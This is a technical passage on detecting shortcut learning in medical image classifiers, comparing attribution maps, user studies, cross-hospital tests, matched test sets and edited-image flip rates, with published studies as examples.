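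The first set of networks did learn a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, but 0.79 on pictures where watermarks were equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced pictures stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then gave all the networks the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whether the network relied on the watermark, had learned it was uninformative, or had trained without it. Across five attribution methods, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, and whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which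 involves no trained model, also highlighted the watermark.

The 2% to 3% may understate the effect of the training condition. It seems to come from pictures with and without the watermark combined, which would hide some of the effect among watermarked pictures. Even among those, the distributions for the two conditions were hard to tell apart by eye, except with one variant of LRP. The researchers also discarded the sign of each attribution, which might have shown that the watermark pushed the biased networks towards "dog" and the others in no particular direction.

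A map can be right to highlight the watermark even in a network that has not learned the shortcut. The networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark affected their output and a correct map should give it some weight. The balanced networks are stronger evidence against the maps, which highlighted the watermark even though it barely affected performance. A network may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the image, and an attribution map does not distinguish that use from a shortcut.

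In another experiment, the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures held the same information and the networks performed about as well as before. But LRP-ε, one of the variants they tested, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, now gave *less* attribution to the watermark's area than to the same area without a watermark. This may be because the baseline in integrated gradients is usually zero, which is far from a bright watermark on the usual scale but close to it on the reversed one. An auditor's impression of what the model relies on can therefore depend on a convention for storing images.

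The tag's visual prominence does not fully explain why the horse classifier's maps highlighted it, though Clark and colleagues argue that it may have mattered more than the model did. The deep network's maps did not concentrate on the tag, and the edits confirmed that only the older classifier depended on it. Without a second model or any edits, however, a highlighted tag in one model's map would be weak evidence that the model depended on the tag.

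The opposite check, whether the highlight falls on the right part of the image, is no more reliable. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) computed 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three chest X-ray classifiers and compared them with boxes that radiologists drew around abnormalities. Even when the classifier was right, at most about 15% of the attribution fell inside the boxes. An auditor who treats attribution outside the relevant anatomy as a sign of a shortcut would suspect all three classifiers. However, the boxes were coarse, and useful evidence may lie outside them.

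A classifier could also be wrong when its attribution fell inside a box. When classifiers named the wrong disease, their maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance. For one classifier, the map covered the abnormality in about half of the missed findings. Zain and colleagues also scrambled the networks' weights to see whether the maps changed, as they should if they depend on what a model has learned. For one network, the maps from before and after scrambling still had a correlation of 0.51.

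### The odds of meeting the cue

The cause-for-concern measure uses only images without the cue. That is a fair model of a hospital that buys a classifier and audits it on its own X-rays, none of which carry the tag from the hospital where the training images came from. It is too pessimistic for an auditor who can sample the training data or a held-out part of it, because some of those images will contain the cue. If a share p of the images contain it and the auditor inspects k maps at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

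P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of images with the cue | 10 maps | 50 maps | 300 maps | Maps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | >99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

For rare cues, the last column is close to 3/p. If the five age classes in the hand X-ray task were equally common, a tag on every pre-puberty image would appear in 20% of the data, and an auditor would very probably see it within fourteen maps. An auditor who checked one class at a time would see it on the first pre-puberty image.

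So an auditor who never encounters a cue as common as this is unlucky or has the wrong data. Meeting the cue is only part of the job, however. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, the auditor also has to explain the output class that the cue favours and notice that the cue is the key to the decision. Suppose a viewer recognises the problem in a share r of the maps that contain the cue. The chance of detection is then

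P = 1 − (1 − pr)ᵏ

With p = 20% and r = 10%, an auditor who views ten maps has an 18% chance of finding the shortcut instead of 89%, and needs 149 maps to reach 95%.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each map gives the viewer an independent chance to notice the shortcut. Someone who thinks of tags as a normal part of an X-ray will ignore the fiftieth as readily as the first. r is then the share of viewers who would ever object, and showing more maps cannot raise the detection rate above r. For a blur that the maps fail to mark, r may be close to zero. Repetition can help in another way, because a highlight in the same corner of many maps is more suspicious than a single one. Clustering maps with SpRAy makes use of this.

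For the hospital without tagged images, more maps of the same kind won't help. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a case in which a classifier misclassified a sheep as a cow because of a planted red patch. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch because the test image didn't contain it. The researchers instead found the training image that had most influenced the prediction and computed which of its pixels mattered, and these were mainly the patch. This method works even when the test image doesn't contain the cue, but it requires access to the training data, which a buyer often lacks.

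### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations on 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that heard about possible spurious signals or to a blinded group that did not.

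Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the auditor has named. The medians were:

| Participants saw | Normal model, blinded | Reliant model, blinded | Normal model, told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
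| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that no blinded group rejected the reliant model. That is true, and a reviewer who approves anything short of a rejection would have let it through. But it is not the same as saying that the maps had no effect. Blinded participants with predictions alone gave both models a 4, while those with SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a 4 and the reliant one a 3. The researchers mark the lower rating as statistically significant. It looks like weak help: the maps moved people from approval to indecision. (They also mark SmoothGrad's effect on the blinded ratings of the normal model, where both medians are 4, so the medians don't show exactly how far the maps improved people's ability to tell the models apart.)

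The audit may well succeed if an undecided rating of 3 leads someone to cut the suspicious object out of a few pictures and run the model again, but it fails if the rating is the final decision. The rating also doesn't show that anyone identified the cue.

Telling participants that spurious signals might be present did not change the SmoothGrad medians. The informed group rejected the model that relied on them only when using TCAV, which can test only concepts that someone has thought to check. Influential training images made blinded participants more cautious about both models, so the images did not help them tell the two apart.

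An earlier experiment also suggests that people can notice a problem in the maps without rejecting the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers and rate whether they would recommend each model. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated-gradients maps, it was 3 for both. For each kind of map, most participants said that the maps of the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected. Some still recommended it, and participants as a group rejected it less firmly than models with other faults, such as wrong training labels.

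The drop may have been larger in 2020 because a whole background is an easier cue to notice. In a separate test with birds on sky and dogs in bamboo forest, the maps put much of their weight on the background. But the 2020 experiment compared the three kinds of map only with one another, so it can't show how much of the drop the maps caused. Participants said they relied mainly on the model's predictions when judging several of the other faults.

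### Information that viewers can't see

A map may contain evidence of a shortcut that a viewer misses. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind a map came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 models, so 0.5 is chance level.

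The reasoning comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections of maps. D is 0 if reliant and normal models produce maps with the same distribution, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Trained classifiers are seldom good enough for the approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

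They first tested the older measures on artificial maps. Their ideal method marked the object for normal models and the cue, or the place where it would be, for models that relied on the cue. On cue-free images of classes unrelated to the cue, it marked the object for both. This method had a cause-for-concern value of 0.991 and pure noise had 0.996, so the measure could not separate an ideal method from a useless one. The new score gave the ideal method 0.82 and noise 0.51. The similarity values of 0.991 and 0.996 are also far above the near-zero figures that Adebayo and colleagues found for random images, presumably because the two groups prepared their images differently. This is another reason not to read the similarity index as an absolute scale.

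On real models, Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise as the cue. With integrated-gradients maps, the classifier's accuracy was 72% to 83% on the first collection and 99% to 100% on the second. On cue-free images from classes unrelated to the cue, it was still at least 98% accurate in the second collection, even though the researchers could see no sign of trouble in those maps. In the first collection, its accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%.

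An auditor has many maps from the same model, so the maps could be useful together even if each is only modestly accurate. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 maps, each 59% accurate, would be right about 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because maps from one model share its peculiarities, so their errors are not independent.

These results are compatible with those of Clark and colleagues, who reduced each map to one number, the relative attribution in the watermark's area. A classifier can use the whole map, and reliance on a cue may change the map in places where no person would think to look. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the usual way of reading a map, checking whether the suspicious object is bright, may make poor use of the information in it.

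Each classifier was trained on 140 models and tested on new models with the same planted cue. The cue was unknown only in the sense that a given image might not show it. In practice, an auditor with a single medical model and an unsuspected cue has no such collection to train on, and would need a classifier trained on squares and stripes to recognise reliance on something else. Cardozo and colleagues report no test of whether a classifier can do this.

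## What do tests on other hospitals and other data catch, and what do they miss?

An attribution audit works only if someone looks at the right map and recognises the cue. An external test requires neither. If the model relied on something peculiar to the old source, its performance on labelled data from a new one should fall. The *generalisation gap* measures the fall:

G = internal performance − external performance

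Internal performance is a model's score on held-out data from the same sources as its training data. Medical researchers usually report both internal and external performance as an AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues described, which recognised the hospital that had taken an X-ray, comes from an early study of this gap. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained the same kind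 of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and tested each model everywhere:

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on its internal test, but only 0.815 in Indiana. A model could achieve much of the internal score without medical knowledge, just by telling the two hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data but only about 20% of the images without pneumonia, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of about ½ × (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

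A network can easily apply that rule. One trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. When a cue is spread across most of the image, an attribution map has no particular place to highlight.

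To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. With equal rates at both, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original gap, because the researchers varied how useful the cue was while keeping the hospitals the same.

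The model trained on both hospitals had the largest gap in the table but also the highest AUC in Indiana, so a buyer there who chose the model with the smallest gap might have chosen a worse one. The Indiana test was also imprecise because it included only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could have missed a real fall of 0.1 from the internal score of 0.750.

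An auditor without the Indiana data could still have found the problem by scoring the model on each training hospital separately. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the models trained on one hospital each. It scored 0.931 only when the test mixed the two hospitals, so that recognising the hospital helped its predictions.

### Other causes of a gap

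A model with no shortcut can also do worse at a new hospital. The simplest reason is a difference in prevalence, which changes some measures even if the model behaves identically. If a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, about 82% of its positive results would be correct at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, but only about 8% at Indiana's. AUC does not depend on prevalence in this way, but average precision does. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared scores on an internal test set from Spain and 79 external images from NIH. It warns against attributing the difference to the change of centre alone, because the two sets also contained different findings in different proportions.

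A model may also do worse at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose, and human readers can serve as a control for this. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, a combination of eight models fell from an AUC of 0.953 on internal data to between 0.803 and 0.809 on data from two other sites. The average for five radiologists fell from 0.919 to 0.751 at one site and 0.670 at the other. Since the radiologists' average fell further than the model's AUC, harder cases or poorer images probably explain much of the model's drop.

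Labelling rules can move the score in either direction. Large public collections often take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports and sometimes misreads them. Suppose that a share *a* of the images labelled positive are really negative, that a share *b* of those labelled negative are really positive, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the model's score. Then

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(true AUC − ½)

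so wrong labels pull the measured value towards chance. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH X-rays with software-made labels and tested it on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi with labels agreed by five radiologists. Averaged over ten findings, its AUC *rose* from 0.829 to 0.893. If the true AUC was 0.893 at both places, label errors with a + b of about 0.16 would explain the whole difference. Cleaner labels could just as well hide a loss of 0.06 from a shortcut, so a gap of zero does not clear a model.

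A model can also still rank cases well but fail in use because its decision threshold no longer fits. When Chapagai and colleagues tested the network at Stanford, its detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82. Adjusting the threshold would recover many of the missed cases, but it would not fix a ranking corrupted by a shortcut.

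A model's performance can differ even between datasets from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, which included patients from a further eleven months of the pandemic.

Several of these differences often occur together. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published model designs on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from a hospital in Granada. The Granada collection contained hand-picked, pre-cropped images from one type of scanner, all taken from the same direction, and its compilers used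 a narrower time window to link an X-ray to a positive COVID-19 test. The poor result is a good reason not to use the models in Granada, but a developer cannot tell from it which of these differences caused the problem.

### How often models do worse elsewhere

Most models perform worse on data from a new source. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that all six models it covered did somewhat worse on independent data. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every model on the other three. Of the 84 external AUCs, 81 were lower than the model's internal AUC.

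The sizes of those losses are less trustworthy than their direction. All seven models that Rafferty and Rajan trained on NIH images scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on Stanford images, which is about chance. Chapagai and colleagues also trained a network on NIH images, but it scored 0.824 on Stanford images, down from 0.857. The two studies used different findings, labels and selections of images, but a fall to chance in all seven models suggests that something in the labels or the preparation of the images may not have matched. Scores also varied widely between similar designs. Two related networks trained on Stanford images scored 0.543 and 0.880 on the same Spanish collection, and each figure came from a single training run.

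Results in other fields are also mixed. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, lists a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside data and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2%. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, also from 2026, found external results about as good as internal ones or better. One result rose from 0.864 to 0.931, which may reflect differences between the patients.

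Testing on a second external dataset can change the conclusion drawn from the first. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, models that detected murmurs in heart recordings performed differently on two external datasets. Two simple models with internal AUCs of 0.670 and 0.690 scored 0.305 and 0.324 on one of them. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the models tended to rank recordings without a murmur above those with one. This could happen if the models relied on a cue whose relationship to murmurs is reversed in the new data, but it could also result from a mistake in matching the labels.

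How researchers collect training data seems to matter a great deal. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier trained for the study that was nearly perfect on held-out images from its source and much worse on two outside groups of patients. By contrast, Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024), in *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, report a small drop in performance, from 0.982 to 0.953, for a model that reads CT scans. They had collected scans of COVID-19, other lung diseases and healthy lungs from a network of twelve Japanese emergency centres, so knowing which hospital a scan came from probably did little to predict the diagnosis.

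All these tests need correct labels from the new site, and a hospital that has just installed a model may have none. Chapagai and colleagues examined whether attribution maps could warn of individual errors in that situation. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, this measure separated true from false positives with an AUC of 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the model's own confidence reached 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based warning system that they had tuned at NIH made the system slightly worse in Hanoi, because positive findings with focused maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. The experiment shows that a plausible map is a poor substitute for labels, but it concerns errors on single patients, not shortcuts, and a model using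 a shortcut inside the chest would have scored well on this measure.

### The COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, many groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups often took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

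They assembled two datasets from four public collections:

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in scientific articles and from websites | 112,120, from the NIH Clinical Center |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I imitated the data behind the published detectors. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner, since both halves came from one region and the same research team had released them. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from both. Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost about half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own held-out images and poorly on Dataset I, so the apparently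 cleaner data had not prevented the drop in performance.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested three other explanations for the gap, but it remained each time. Large networks might be especially prone to learning spurious cues, so they tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features. They had also trained the original networks to recognise fourteen other conditions, so they trained one on COVID-19 alone. Finally, "positive" might have meant different things in different datasets. Images in scientific articles probably show visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish hospitals labelled patients by laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

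These checks make shortcuts the most likely main cause. Image quality or unusually striking cases could also have contributed, since pictures taken from articles may differ from hospital files in both respects.

#### From highlighted regions to edited images

According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers set out to identify the shortcuts after they had seen performance drop on new data. They began with attribution maps. Their method, Expected Gradients, is a version of integrated gradients that uses many real images as baselines and averages the results:

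φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here x′ is a random COVID-negative training image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and notes that occurred only in images from articles. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which suggested that the networks used the patient's position or the direction of the X-ray beam.

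For a different view of the data, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image-translating networks. Network G turns a negative image x into one that looks positive, and network F turns a positive image y into one that looks negative. Two further networks try to tell the translations from real images, and their successes count against G and F. The training penalty also includes

E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖

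which is small if translating an image there and back restores it. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the class. The translators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and notes and altered the borders of the image. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned a translated image to its new class.

The translations show how positive and negative images in the dataset differ, but a detector might not use all of those differences. The detector's response to a complete translation doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs, so the researchers edited single features by hand.

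They exchanged the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies them by about a million. Pasting anything into an X-ray may change a network's output, so as a control they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-value was (r + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where r is the number of random swaps with a larger effect than the marker swap. The published p-values imply that r was 0 for the positive image and 4 for the negative one.

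They tested position in a similar way, moving the shoulder region of a negative image up to the top corners because shoulders in positive images tended to reach the top border. The log odds rose by 6.57, and again only about 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These results from individual images show that a marker or a shoulder can strongly affect the output, but estimating how many diagnoses depended on them would require edits across the whole test set.

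Finally, the researchers tested whether other cues could persist across hospitals. They trained separate networks to predict the patient's sex and the beam's direction, and both networks still worked well on the other dataset. They also averaged the images in each collection and found that positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets.

| Possible shortcut | What the maps suggested | What other evidence established |
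|---|---|---|
| Laterality markers | Often highlighted | Swapping them changed the output far more than nearly all random patches did |
| Shoulder position | Often highlighted | Moving the shoulders raised the odds of COVID-19, and average images differed in a similar way in both datasets |
| Arrows and notes | Highlighted in images from articles | The image translators added and removed them, but no separate edit isolated their effect |
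| Direction of the beam | Hinted at by highlighted edges and heart outlines | A separate network could predict it in both datasets, which doesn't show that the COVID-19 detector used it |
| Sex | No clear sign | A separate network could predict it in both datasets, which doesn't show that the COVID-19 detector used it |

The maps mainly helped the researchers choose which features to edit. The image translators and the average images also highlighted the markers and the borders, so the researchers might have chosen the same edits without the maps.

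### Shortcuts that transfer

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external tests alone are insufficient because a shortcut may work as well at the new hospital as at the old one. They also concluded that explanation methods should be required before clinical use. The first conclusion is logically sound, and Zech and colleagues had already given an example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A model that relies on drains will do well at any hospital where many X-rays show patients already under treatment. In an emergency department, it may miss patients who still need a diagnosis.

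A small calculation shows how an external score treats the two kinds of shortcut. Suppose a model decides by majority vote among three signals:

- the appearance of the lung, which gives the right answer for 70% of patients everywhere;
- a chest drain, whose presence or absence matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at both hospitals;
- a marker style, which matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second.

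Half of the patients have a collapsed lung, and the signals err independently of one another. If their accuracies are a, b and c, the majority is right with probability

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

For comparison, take a second model that uses only the appearance of the lung.

| Test | Model with both shortcuts | Model that uses only the lung |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (internal) | 95.3% | 70% |
| Second hospital (external) | 80.0% | 70% |
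| Second hospital, drain matches the diagnosis | 85.0% | 70% |
| Second hospital, drain contradicts the diagnosis | 35.0% | 70% |
| Second hospital, average group accuracy | 60.0% | 70% |

The 15.3-point gap comes entirely from the marker. The external test catches that shortcut, but the drain still helps prediction at the second hospital, so the model with two shortcuts scores ten points higher than the one without shortcuts. Splitting the same external data by whether patients have a drain reverses the ranking. The model with two shortcuts is right about only 35% of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, who are a minority group.

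The drain shortcut exists in real models. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained pneumothorax classifiers on Stanford images and tested them on images from Stanford and NIH. Each test used 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 without. They varied how many of the positive images showed a drain:

| Positive test images | AUC at Stanford | AUC at NIH |
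|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The overall external score in the first row shows only that the model loses 0.066 at NIH. The other rows show that its performance there depends heavily on whether the patient has a drain. Splitting the results this way required drain labels but no attribution map. The split does not fully prove that the model relies on the drain, because a collapsed lung may look different in patients who have one. An edited image would test this reliance more directly. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites similar findings for several models based on CLIP, so the problem is not confined to older networks.

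### Matched test sets

Splitting by one cue works if the auditor has thought of that cue. Matching can control for many recorded variables at once. The auditor chooses patients without the disease who resemble the patients with it, so that age, scanner or department no longer predicts the diagnosis. If the model depended on those variables, its score will fall.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with hip X-rays. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.78 on the ordinary test set. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose the comparison images in increasingly strict ways:

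| Comparison images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient variables and hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier was no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues exposed the confounding using only images from the ordinary test data, without an external hospital or an attribution map. When they repeated the procedure on another group's fracture detector, its AUC stayed at 0.99. This suggests that matching does not ruin every model's score, though they had fewer variables to match on in the second case. Because they matched on several variables at once, the result also doesn't show which ones the first classifier had used.

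The same approach undercut much of the work on diagnosing COVID-19 from sound. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers that reported evidence for such classifiers, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, and their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on a random split. When they matched infected and uninfected people by age, gender and reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619.

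Recruitment caused this. Most participants had taken a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms predicted infection much better among them than in the general population. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 in the study and would be about 0.15 in a random sample of the population. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting from the recordings that someone was ill, and an external dataset recruited the same way could preserve that advantage. Whether a cough counts as a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose, since COVID-19 does cause coughing. Coppock and colleagues wanted the recordings to add something that a questionnaire could not. The classifier failed by that standard, scoring 0.68 on an external dataset where a model that used reported symptoms scored 0.81.

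Matching can control only for differences that someone has measured. The remaining 0.619 might reflect a real effect of COVID-19 on how people sound, or an unmeasured difference such as the rooms where they recorded themselves. The researchers suspected that unmeasured differences explained at least some of it.

### Would a better external set have caught the COVID-19 shortcuts?

Dataset II had the same flaw as Dataset I. Its positive images came from one collection and its negative images from another, so differences between collections still predicted the diagnosis in the external test. The finding that positioning could transfer therefore partly reflects how the researchers built that test. It supports a warning against external data assembled this way more than a conclusion about external tests in general.

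A better test would use patients who came to one hospital in the same period with suspected COVID-19, some infected and some not. Marker style, image processing and the hospital's usual positioning would be much the same in both classes, and the tester would not have to list these cues beforehand. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes a test close to this. Three published COVID-19 detectors had AUCs above 0.93 on the open data normally used to assess them, but on images from hospitals in Leeds they could not distinguish between realistic groups of patients.

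Some cues would remain even there. Sicker patients more often have an X-ray in bed with a portable machine, which changes the direction of the beam, and men and women may have different infection rates. Hospitals usually record sex and beam direction, so a tester could match patients on them or report separate scores for each group. The same checks are needed for departments. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and that pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used different makes of scanner, and one stored its images with black and white reversed.

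A single-hospital test with matching would thus probably have revealed every cue in the COVID-19 study through a drop in performance, but it would not have shown that the markers were responsible. To establish that, the developers would still have had to suspect the markers, based on an attribution map or a comparison of the two image collections, and then test the suspicion by swapping them.

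## What can edited and masked inputs prove?

Two hospitals differ in many ways, so a fall in accuracy between them can have many causes. An edited image should differ from its original in only one way, so if the model's output changes, the edit caused the change. But it is hard to alter only the feature the auditor intends to change.

### Flip rates and control edits

Take n inputs and make an edited copy x̃ᵢ of each input xᵢ, changing the suspected cue but not the right answer. If ŷ(x) is the class the model chooses, the *flip rate* is

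F = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ(x̃ᵢ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use the same quantity during training to check whether a model still depends on a cue. The *mean change* uses the model's score f for one class instead:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (f(x̃ᵢ) − f(xᵢ))

A flip rate counts only changed predictions, so it misses a fall in the score from 0.99 to 0.55. A mean change can be zero if the edit raises half the scores and lowers the other half. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) instead counts how often inserting a pattern changes the score by more than a set amount. By this measure, networks could learn a pattern from as few as one to three training images. An ordinary test set would probably contain no example of a cue that rare.

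Cutting and pasting also disturbs an image in ways unrelated to the cue, so the auditor needs a control edit of equal size. Suppose a model correctly classifies 200 photographs of waterbirds on water, and an auditor replaces the water with land. The model's answer changes for 130 photographs, a flip rate of 65%. For the control, the auditor replaces the same area with water from another photograph, which leaves similar seams. This flips 20 answers, or 10%.

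| | Control flips the answer | Control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land flips the answer | 15 | 115 | 130 |
| Land does not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The background's effect is the difference between the two rates, 55 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 47 to 63). Both edits start from the same photographs, so the auditor can also compare them image by image. In this comparison, 115 answers flipped only with the land background and 5 flipped only with the control. The 1,000 random patches in the COVID-19 marker swap were a control of this kind.

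A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a model answers "waterbird" whenever it detects either water or reeds, replacing the water won't change its answer for a photograph that also has reeds. The auditor would have to remove both to discover that the model relies on them.

### Searching with edits

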